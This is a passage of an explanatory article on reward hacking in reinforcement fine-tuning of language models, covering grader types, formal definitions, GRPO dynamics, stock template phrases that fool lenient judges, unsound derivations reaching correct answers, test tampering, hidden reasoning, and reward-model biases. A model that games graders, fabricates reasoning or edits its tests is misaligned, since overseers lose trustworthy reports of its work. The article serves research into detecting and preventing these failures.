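# Reward hacking through answer patterns in the reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

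## What is reinforcement fine-tuning, and when does a high score count as reward hacking?

Reinforcement fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to write and follow instructions. The model produces several answers to a problem, a grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics, programming and other tasks with some way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

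In reinforcement fine-tuning, the grader's score is a proxy for what the designers want, and training can raise the score without achieving that goal. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a language model, the hack can consist only of text, such as a confident stock opening, polished steps that don't contribute to the answer, or a correct answer with a flawed derivation.

### The training loop

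In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate fixed correct responses. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes replacing these responses with a programmable grader that scores whatever the model writes. The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the rule that picks an action, which here is a whole answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the scoring with the problem of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The correct sum is 77. Suppose the policy writes four answers.

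1. It adds 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 and gets 77.
2. It forgets the 2 and gets 75.
3. It counts 9 as a prime, leaves out 2 and 7, and gets 77 because the mistakes cancel.
4. It counts 1 as a prime and gets 78.

A grader that compares the last number with 77 returns 1, 0, 1, 0, so the third answer gets the same score as the first. The algorithm then shifts the model's weights a little, making answers like the first and third more probable and answers like the second and fourth less probable. The model then samples new answers to this problem and many others, and the cycle repeats. Lambert notes that such training can pass over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas supervised training on instructions makes one or two passes. The gains also carry over to problems outside the training set, which is a main purpose of the training.

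Left alone, the loop can take the policy a long way from where it started. KL divergence measures how far. For a trained model P and a starting model Q, it is the sum, over all possible outputs x, of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows large when the trained model often writes what the starting model almost never wrote. If a phrase opened 1% of answers before training and opens half of them afterwards, that change alone comes to about 1.6 in natural-log units. Many developers therefore train for

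average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model),

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to home. Lambert reports that the makers of many reasoning models have dropped this penalty, as training runs grew longer and reward functions became, in Lambert's view, less prone to over-optimisation.

### Two methods called RFT

The abbreviation RFT can mean either reinforcement fine-tuning or rejection fine-tuning. Rejection fine-tuning, also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, was applied to mathematics in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023). The model writes many solutions, a filter removes those with a wrong final answer, and supervised training continues on the rest. The lucky 77 above would pass this filter. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) expresses the method as a coefficient on each answer, which is 1 if the final answer is right and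 0 if it is wrong. Wrong answers therefore have no effect on training, whereas a reinforcement method can make them less likely. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) still uses RFT to mean rejection fine-tuning.

The term "reinforcement fine-tuning" was in use before any company sold the technique as a product. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) used it, along with the abbreviation RFT, in October of that year. Three months later, *ReFT* (2024) proposed "reinforced fine-tuning" for mathematical problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Research Program for tasks that are easy to grade against a correct answer, and *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) credits the technique to OpenAI. *OpenRFT* (2024) distinguishes ReFT, which teaches a model to reason at length, from OpenAI's version, which specialises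 a model that already does so. OpenAI is phasing out the product and will end self-serve creation of fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, but the name is still used for the general method.

### Four kinds of grader

What the loop teaches depends heavily on what the grader takes in.

Developers build a preference reward model from comparisons. People or another AI system mark which of two answers is better, and the model is trained to give the better one a higher score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual objective constrains only the difference between the two scores. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with another. The model's input is the problem and the whole answer. It normally has no reference answer to check against, so the score depends on what preferred answers tended to look like.

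A language-model judge is a language model with grading instructions in its prompt. OpenAI's *Graders*, another guide for developers, gives an example in which the judge is instructed to score an answer 1 if it matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if it is somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise. The developer decides what goes into the prompt, but including a reference does not guarantee that the judge will actually compare the answer with it. The judge generates its score as text, and the answer being graded is part of the prompt, so the answer itself can influence the score.

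Process reward models score each step of a solution, given the problem and the steps before it, often as correct, neutral or incorrect. Lambert points out that these labels record whether a step is correct, not whether the solution is on the right path. A series of true but useless remarks can therefore score well. Some developers instead label each step with an estimate of the chance that it leads to a correct final answer, which Liu and colleagues call a value-based label. This takes usefulness into account, but an invalid step can still score well if it is likely to lead to the right answer.

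The simplest verifier is rule-based. A short program extracts the final answer, typically from a marked box, and compares it with the reference. It does not check the derivation. Training with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the term, recalls that the first choice was "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The team changed it because some tasks can be checked reliably but have no single right answer. For example, many different programs can pass the same tests.

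Lambert writes that most set-ups with a verifier need no learned reward model because "the models are robust to over-optimization in these domains". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that rewarding only final answers encourages guessing and fabricated reasoning. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a program that compares numbers is hard to fool about the number, while Wang and colleagues are worried about how the model arrived at it.

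Developers can also combine graders. In OpenAI's worked example of reinforcement fine-tuning, half the score comes from an exact match on a short label and half from a language model's rating of the explanation. An answer with the right label and a worthless explanation would still get half the full score.

### The formal definition, tried on three answers

The grader's score is the proxy reward. The true reward is the score an answer deserves based on what the designers wanted. Training uses the proxy because the true reward is usually too hard to write down or takes too many resources to compute for every answer.

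Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns. A proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, even though the attic is worth 1 to the owner and the other two rooms together are worth 2.

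Both inequalities are strict, so ties do not count. Here are three answers to the prime-number problem, graded by a rule-based verifier.

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward if the derivation matters | True reward if only the number matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template response: "Let us work through this carefully, step by step", and no number | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsound correct answer: 9 counted as a prime, 2 and 7 missing, total 77 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
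| Sound solution: the right eight primes, total 77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the derivation matters, and consider only policies that always give the same one of these answers. The unsound answer ties with the sound one on the proxy and with the template on the true reward. The proxy and true reward never rank two of these policies in strictly opposite orders, so the verifier is technically unhackable under the definition.

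That verdict is misleading because a language model draws its answers from a probability distribution instead of giving one fixed answer. Suppose one policy always writes the unsound 77, and another writes the sound solution 60% of the time and 75 the rest of the time. The verifier gives the first policy an average of 1 and the second 0.6, but their true rewards are 0 and 0.6. The proxy is hackable because it reverses the true ranking of the two policies.

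The template response scores 0 here, but suppose a more lenient grader, such as a language-model judge, accepts it (a false positive) while still correctly rejecting 75. A policy that writes only the template then averages 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, so it too gets a higher proxy score than the policy that solves the problem six times in ten.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies is rich enough to include small variations of every mixture, and the true reward is not constant, a proxy is always hackable unless it is constant or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of their result for finite lists of policies, showing that useful unhackable proxies exist if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Visit counts record how often each policy reaches each situation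 and action. A language model with adjustable probabilities is much closer to the rich set of policies than to a finite list.

So nearly every practical grader is hackable in this sense, and the label is little help in predicting which ones will cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. A grader counts as hackable if the problem could arise for some pair of policies, even if an actual training run never reaches the bad one.

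*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a later definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues in 2024. Under this definition, a proxy reward is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the starting policy did. A model that starts with sound solutions six times in ten and ends up producing only templates meets this definition.

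Both definitions exclude a milder case. Suppose that training the same starting model leaves its sound solutions alone but turns every 75 into an unsound 77. The proxy reward rises from 0.6 to 1, while the true reward stays at 0.6. There is no reversal and no loss, but 0.4 of the final proxy reward comes from unsound solutions. Everyday usage also counts this as reward hacking, which it takes to mean gaining proxy reward in ways that do not gain true reward, or that lose it.

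### Misleading the grader and tampering with it

In all the examples so far, the grader, whether a program or a model, works as its developers built it, and the answer exploits something that the grader fails to check. In tampering, the policy instead changes the process that produces the score, for instance by rewriting the tests that its own code has to pass. Wang and colleagues class tampering as "environment-level" exploitation, separate from surface features that inflate a score, fabricated reasoning, and the manipulation of a judge.

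Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They call the boundary "somewhat imprecise" because a reward function could in principle penalise the tampering itself. The boundary is clear enough in practice for a policy that can only write an answer. Such a policy has no test file to edit, and a sentence that induces a judge to give full marks is part of its answer rather than tampering.

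Reward hacking can also be open or hidden, depending on whether it shows in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. In open hacking, the chain of thought states the shortcut, so a person who reads it will catch the hack. For example, the model might remark that the checker reads only the box, so any route to 77 will do. In hidden hacking, the chain of thought shows a plausible derivation that did not produce the answer, and a reader may well approve it.

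"Hidden" describes the text, whether or not there was any intention to deceive. The answer with the cancelling mistakes may be neither open nor hidden, but simply an error that happened to earn a high score. It becomes a problem when training makes the model repeat it regularly. A rule-based verifier gives all of these answers the same score. A grader that reads the reasoning can mark down the open version, but if it cannot tell a real derivation from a convincing fake, it will score the hidden version higher.

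### When only the answer was asked for

People disagree about whether a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning is a hack when the problem asked only for a number, though the disagreement shows more in how they word their definitions than in open argument. OpenAI's documentation contains both views. In its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI describes a model that has hacked its grader as one that earns high scores "without actually being correct", which would exclude the unsound 77. In its guide to graders, OpenAI describes a shortcut that earns high scores "without real skill", which would include it.

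One argument against calling this reward hacking is that true reward means what the designers wanted. If they wanted the number, the last column of the table applies, and proxy and true reward agree on every answer, so there is nothing to hack. A more practical argument is that few wrong derivations produce 77 by accident. *Self-Explore* (2024) holds that where many different answers are possible, as with numbers, a correct one strongly indicates that the reasoning behind it is likely free of errors.

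That argument is sound for unselected answers but weaker for a policy after thousands of updates, because training reinforces any answer that reaches the right number, including the rare ones that do so by accident. Wang and colleagues therefore count fabricated reasoning behind a correct answer as a form of reward hacking.

Whether the unsound 77 counts as a hack depends on whether the designers wanted this one number or a model that can add up primes. The formal definition can't settle this, because it takes the true reward as given. People who pay for training nearly always want a model that can add up primes, so for them the 77 is a hack even though the number is right. The faulty rule behind it would pass another test on the primes below 30, where the same mistakes cancel and give the correct total of 129, but on the primes below 8 it gives 8 instead of 17.

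## Why does training find a stock phrase before it finds a solution?

Reinforcement fine-tuning can only strengthen answers that the policy already writes occasionally. Whether it favors a stock phrase or a correct solution therefore depends on how often the policy writes each one and how often the grader accepts it. On a hard problem, a lenient grader can accept the phrase far more often than the solution, and the phrase can then become the policy's usual answer even if it was rare at first.

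### One template among eight answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this training, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives every answer an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the answer's own reward. The update then moves each answer's probability up or down in proportion to its advantage, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rate or Fate?*.

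When the policy can't yet solve a problem, GRPO might sample eight answers. Seven attempt a solution and end in a wrong number, and the eighth is a template response, "Let us work through this carefully, step by step", that a lenient judge accepts. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The template's advantage is 0.875/0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each of the other seven gets −0.125/0.331 ≈ −0.38. One of those seven may have set the problem up correctly and made a mistake only in the last line, but GRPO penalizes it as much as the other six.

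If the grader accepts k answers out of G, each accepted answer has an advantage of √((G − k)/k). With eight answers, that is 2.65 if one is accepted, 1 if four are and 0.38 if seven are, so an answer is reinforced most strongly when it is the only one accepted. If the grader accepts all eight or none, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the problem. On hard problems, the template is often the only answer accepted, and without it the group would produce no update.

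Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Suppose all eight answers are correct and earn 1, but the grader adds 0.01 to one of them for its layout. That answer's advantage is again about 2.65, because the size of the bonus cancels out.

### A race between two strategies

To see what happens over many updates, let the policy have just two strategies. It writes the template in a share x of its samples and makes an honest attempt in the rest. The grader accepts the template 70% of the time. Honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, and the grader accepts exactly those that succeed. In the simplest version of the dynamics, known as the natural-gradient or replicator form,

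dx/dt = x(1 − x)(0.70 − 0.05).

Biologists use the same equation for natural selection, where a type spreads if its fitness exceeds the population's average. The equation is simpler in terms of the log-odds, L = ln(x/(1 − x)), which grow at a constant rate, dL/dt = 0.65.

Suppose the template starts at 2% of samples, so L = ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ −3.89. The template makes up half of all samples when L = 0, which takes 3.89/0.65 ≈ 6 units of training. (The number of updates in a unit depends on the learning rate.) Over those 6 units, the average proxy reward rises from 0.063 to 0.375, which looks like a large improvement, but the share of correct answers falls from 4.9% to 2.5%.

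At the start, honest attempts receive more of the total reward than templates do, because accepted honest answers make up 4.9% of all samples and accepted templates make up 1.4%. But honest attempts are 98% of the samples, so their average reward is 0.05, slightly below the overall average of 0.063. The average reward for a template is 0.70.

If honest attempts instead succeed 80% of the time and the grader is unchanged, the growth rate becomes 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10, and the template shrinks from 2% of samples to about 1.1% after 6 units.

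| Honest attempts succeed | Grader accepts templates | Growth rate of log-odds | Time from 2% to half of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | +0.65 | 6 units |
| 5% | 10% | +0.05 | 78 units |
| 60% | 70% | +0.10 | 39 units |
| 80% | 70% | −0.10 | never |

A template answer spreads during training when the grader accepts it more often than genuine attempts to solve the problem succeed. This is more likely when problems are hard and graders are lenient. Researchers have found more shortcuts on harder problems and have seen real training runs collapse onto templates.

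### What the race leaves out

The model ignores the KL penalty and treats one problem in isolation, with acceptance rates that never change. It also gets GRPO's timing wrong. Rad and colleagues derive a law of motion for GRPO with an extra factor of x(1 − x), which is tiny when a strategy is rare, and with the reward gap divided by the standard deviation. In the notation used here,

dx/dt = [x(1 − x)]² × 0.65/σ(x).

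With these numbers and the same learning rate, the template needs about 26 units instead of 6 to reach half of all samples, but the direction is the same. Under either law, a strategy that starts at exactly zero stays at zero.

The most important simplification is that all honest attempts become more or less likely together, while their success rate stays fixed at 5%. Training is meant to raise that rate by reinforcing the attempts that succeed. If it could reinforce correct solutions separately from failed attempts, each correct solution would receive a reward of 1, compared with 0.70 for the template, and training would favor the correct solutions.

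Rad and colleagues assume exactly this. They sort answers into correct and incorrect and show that the outcome depends on the sign of

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of incorrect answers accepted).

Incorrect answers die out if J is positive, however noisy the grader is, and take over if J is negative. In training runs on Python programming problems with artificial noise, the direction of learning changed at J = 0, as the theory predicts. In the race above, J starts at about 0.985, because nearly all wrong answers are failed attempts that the grader rejects. J is still about 0.30 when nearly every sample is a template. By this rule the policy should learn to solve the problem, but in the two-strategy model it learns the template.

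Whether training finds a stock phrase or a good method first depends on how easily the policy can learn each. The phrase has a large advantage because it fits every problem. Rewarding it on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, whereas rewarding a correct solution mostly strengthens the methods that problem needed. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that surface features that raise the score are easier to produce than better reasoning, so optimisation shifts probability towards them.

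Controlled experiments support the pessimistic view for errors that a policy can learn to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to an exact verifier. Moderate random errors only delayed learning, in line with Rad and colleagues. Errors tied to a pattern in the answer did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer that was roughly right, it was accepting nearly all of the models' wrong answers by about step 50, and progress stalled.

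The verifier that accepted any output containing the word "Certainly" also led to a plateau. The model put the word at the front and kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, but since every answer now earned full marks, it had nothing left to learn from. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. Egashira and colleagues also found that the error rate at the start of training did not reliably predict the outcome, since a verifier that rarely erred at first could still cause a total collapse.

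### Ties between answers

When a template receives a reward of 0.70 against 0.05 for the alternative, the gap is enough to explain why training finds it. Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning are a different case, because a rule-based verifier gives them the same reward as those reached by sound reasoning. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how such ties affect the optimal policy.

Xu treats writing as a series of choices, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. Let Q(s, a) be the best total reward still available after adding token a to the text s. The values of Q change smoothly with the reward function R:

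max |Q₁ − Q₂| ≤ max |R₁ − R₂| / (1 − γ).

A small change in the reward function R can sharply change which token the best policy chooses. If one token is strictly best at every point, and remains so for all nearby reward functions, then a small change in R leaves the best policy close to where it was. But if two tokens tie, then for any ε > 0, some reward function within ε of R makes one of them strictly better, and a policy that always picks the best token switches to it. If the policy had split its choices evenly among m tied tokens, its probabilities jump by (m − 1)/m in total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of choices. Since m is at least 2, this jump is at least a half.

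In the prime-number problem from the previous section, the sound and unsound derivations of 77 both earn a reward of 1. A bonus of 0.01 for brevity would make the shorter derivation the only optimal answer, and that is the unsound one if checking each number for primality makes the derivation longer. Designers can also break ties deliberately, and Xu gives formatting bonuses and length penalties as examples. A KL penalty breaks ties too, in favour of whatever the starting model tended to write.

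Xu also formalizes the "clever slacker". The true reward is R_true = R_train + R_missing, where R_missing might measure the validity of the reasoning. Suppose a policy is optimal for R_train, but at some point it reaches, another token would be equally good for R_train and better for R_missing than the policy's own behaviour. Then the policy is not optimal for R_true. This is close to common sense, because training on R_train does not reinforce a quality that R_train does not reward.

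These theorems describe the best policy, which a training run may take very long to approach. In the replicator model, a bonus of 0.01 moves the log-odds by 0.01 per unit of time, so a strategy would need about 389 units to go from 2% to half of samples. GRPO can be much faster on easy problems, because when all eight answers are correct, dividing by the standard deviation turns that bonus into a full-sized advantage. Xu proves that adding a reward for randomness, called entropy regularisation, removes the jumps, so that small changes in reward produce only small changes in behaviour. However, it also makes the policy more random, which loses some reward.

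### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the path of training as well as its end point. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, and training that follows the exact gradient of the reward in continuous time. Let p_G be the probability of a correct answer and p_H the probability of an accepted wrong one, which they call a hack. The reward is p = p_G + p_H, and the hacked share is q = p_H/p. With a dot for the rate of change, reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if, at some moment,

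p · q̇ > (1 − q) · ṗ.

The left side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers overall. At the start of the two-strategy race, the loss is about 0.0071 and the gain is about 0.0064, so correctness falls from the first step.

A second result gives the condition for the hacked share to grow. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in the model's weights that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. The hacked share grows exactly when

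(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. Learning to box numbers neatly could be such a change, if hacks have even neater boxes than correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so it does more to increase the share of hacks when they are already common.

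Whether hacks spread depends on the starting mix of answers. In the simplest example that Moya and colleagues work out, there is one answer of each kind, each with a separately adjustable score, and the hacked share grows only if hacks are already more common than correct answers. Starting from 4.9% correct answers and 1.4% accepted templates, the correct answers would pull ahead, the opposite of the two-strategy result. In simulations with a more complex policy, correctness fell throughout when hacks made up half of the accepted answers at the start, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and rose steadily when they made up 10%.

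The training record does not show which of these is happening. It contains the problems, the sampled answers, the verifier's scores and everything computed from them, and all of it would be identical if every accepted answer were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using this record alone can tell whether there are hacks, and that no adjustment based on it can be guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers. Their proofs cover every way of labeling answers correct or incorrect that fits the verifier's scores, including absurd ones in which "Let us work through this carefully" is the right answer to a sum. A person who knows what a sum is can rule those out, and Moya and colleagues say that their theorems may not apply when such knowledge is available.

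Their remedy is to bring in outside knowledge through audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct. Let g be the gradient of the reward and h the gradient of the probability of audited hacks. The obvious correction is to push against h, but that can also suppress correct answers that share features with the hacks. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of h that lies along g, leaving h⊥, and train with

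g − λh⊥,

where λ sets the strength. Since h⊥ is perpendicular to g, the acceptance rate grows as fast as before at that moment, so whatever probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers. If the audits cover all the hacks that the policy produces, and λ‖h⊥‖² > h · g, hacks become rarer and correct answers more common. Under a further assumption, that the correction keeps a minimum strength κ, the hacked share at time t is at most

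e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)),

where D is an upper limit on the pressure towards hacks. The initial hacks fade away exponentially, but steady pressure can leave a remainder.

The test on a language model trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, to replace digits by given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of each answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying it was a hack that passed the check with a wrong answer. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the auditor checked every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it checked a quarter of them.

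Those are large effects from modest auditing, but the set-up made the hack easy both to learn and to correct. The hints put a ready-made hack in every prompt, and 30% of the demonstrations in the model's earlier supervised training were hacks. The audits were also always right, whereas on real problems an auditor may be no better than the grader at spotting a polished but invalid proof.

### Phrases and coin tosses that raised accuracy

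The arithmetic so far suggests that paying for a phrase should ruin a model. Some experiments from 2025 found the opposite.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics with a "reasoning pattern reward" that did not check the answer. It gave 0.025 for each appearance of any of 40 chosen phrases, such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1, with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 70.21%, compared with 75.85% using a correct verifier. In a separate run, they reversed the rewards for a random 40% of the problems, and accuracy still peaked at 72.02%. When they reversed 50%, training collapsed. Rad and colleagues' rule fits these noise results well, since J is 0.2 when 40% of the rewards are wrong and zero when half are.

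The phrase experiment is weaker evidence that templates are harmless than its peak performance suggests. Lv and colleagues took the phrases from the output of a model they had already trained with correct rewards, so the list carried some information about what good answers looked like. The gain also didn't last. The model learned to keep revisiting its reasoning from slightly different angles, which escaped the repetition penalty, and ran out of room before giving a final answer. In one example, it had already reached the correct answer but kept going.

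In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the information altogether. They used several kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | Change on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | +29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
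| Anything in the answer box | +13.8 |

The same useless rewards rarely helped the Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Lv and colleagues likewise found Llama-3.1-8B much less tolerant of noise than Qwen.

A reward decided by coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model already had. Shao and colleagues point to a habit they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with any of the useless rewards raised the share of answers containing code to about 90% or more, and accuracy rose with it.

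Shao and colleagues attribute the increase in code under coin-toss rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 10% can rise only to 12%, but a token at 90% can never hit its limit, since that would be 108%. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tended to write. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the steady gain in accuracy disappeared, and accuracy drifted up or down by chance. In their February 2026 revision, they make clipping the main explanation and add that such gains need not reflect any real improvement in capability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is.

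Another explanation is that Qwen's original training data contained the benchmark problems and their solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to this contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network, through which training seems to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, the paper counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion.

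Shao and colleagues' own results give some support to the contamination explanation. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, random and incorrect rewards each raised accuracy by 10.2 points. On the 2025 exam, which was released after the models' training data cutoff, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Some of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Prompting alone can produce large gains. Shao and colleagues raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points just by making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python".

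Useless rewards can also do harm. Egashira and colleagues cite Zhu and Kang (2026), who found that performance collapsed completely when the reference answers were randomised, and that wrong answers from another language model reduced the gains.

The word "python" appears in both sets of experiments, with opposite results. When Shao and colleagues rewarded any answer that contained it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in more than 99% of its answers within 20 steps, and its accuracy rose. Egashira and colleagues' models also learned to write Python-like code, but then invented the output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one model answer reported about −33.05. Training led the models to the word in both cases, but the effect on accuracy depended on the habits that came with it.

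## What do reward models trained on preferences mistake for quality?

A preference reward model scores answers higher when they have features that the winning answers in its training comparisons tend to have. These include correctness, but also length, lists, a confident tone and the layout of a worked solution. Treating these other features as quality does little harm on ordinary answers, but in reinforcement fine-tuning the policy can learn to add them to every answer.

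### From comparisons to scores

The usual training method rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the formula turns the gap between two scores into the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison is −ln P(preferred answer beats the other), and training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss.

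Suppose an annotator prefers the sound solution to the prime-number problem, which gets 77, over one that forgets the 2 and gets 75. The reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that the sound solution is preferred, so the loss is −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37. Training raises the first score and lowers the second, with a gradient of size 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. Once the gap reaches 3, the predicted chance is 95% and the gradient has shrunk to 0.05. If the annotator had instead preferred the answer of 75, the loss at the initial scores would have been 1.17, and training would have moved the scores the other way with a gradient of size 0.69.

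The label records which answer won and nothing about why. The annotator may have checked the sum, or may have liked the neater page.

### How a layout earns points of its own

A reward model can learn to reward a feature that no annotator cares about. Suppose every comparison pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, and annotators always choose the correct one regardless of layout. Suppose also that 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong answers have numbered steps and a boxed result. Only the correct answer has this layout in 42% of pairs (0.7 × 0.6), and only the wrong one has it in 12% (0.3 × 0.4). When the layouts differ, the answer with numbered steps and a boxed result therefore wins 78% of the time (42/54).

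A reward model that can detect layout but can't check arithmetic minimises its loss by adding ln(42/12) ≈ 1.25 points for the layout. It will then score a neatly laid out 75 above a bare 77. The model rewards layout because layout is easier to detect than correctness. A model that could recognise correct answers would not need the layout to predict the choices, since correctness already explains all of them.

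More comparisons of the same kind would only estimate the 1.25 more precisely. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

Real training data has such imbalances. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which is used to train many openly available reward models. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that scored answers on just one of these features would match those rates by adding 0.64 points for a list or 0.18 for jargon.

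### Measured biases

To test how reward models respond to such features, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, so they rewrote each result again to remove the feature and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models trained on the Skywork data scored the same pairs.

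The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half for vagueness and jargon. Across the five features, answers with more of a feature tended to get slightly less approval from humans (an average correlation of −0.12) but clearly more from reward models (+0.36).

Lists were the exception. Reward models and people disagreed on only about 15% of pairs, because people liked lists too. This agreement does little to help with grading mathematics, since a reward model that matches human preferences perfectly will still score a wrong answer higher when it is written as a list.

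*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on unedited chatbot answers from a public archive of human votes. It used only pairs in which voters had preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least as heavily formatted. The models agreed with the voters between 20% and 51% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Because the pairs were selected this way, the results show how the models behave when style and human preference conflict, but not how often that happens. Noise in the votes can't explain why four of the five models did much worse than chance. Editing only the last layer of the worst model, which turns its internal representation into a score, raised its agreement from 20% to 56%.

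Correcting one bias in a reward model can worsen another. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was the rejected one, disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, two features the reward models had not overrated before.

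To study the effect in training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with GRPO against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused the changes. A benchmark of fixed answers would not detect this, because it doesn't include the answers the policy learns to write after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to show it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

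### When more reward means worse answers

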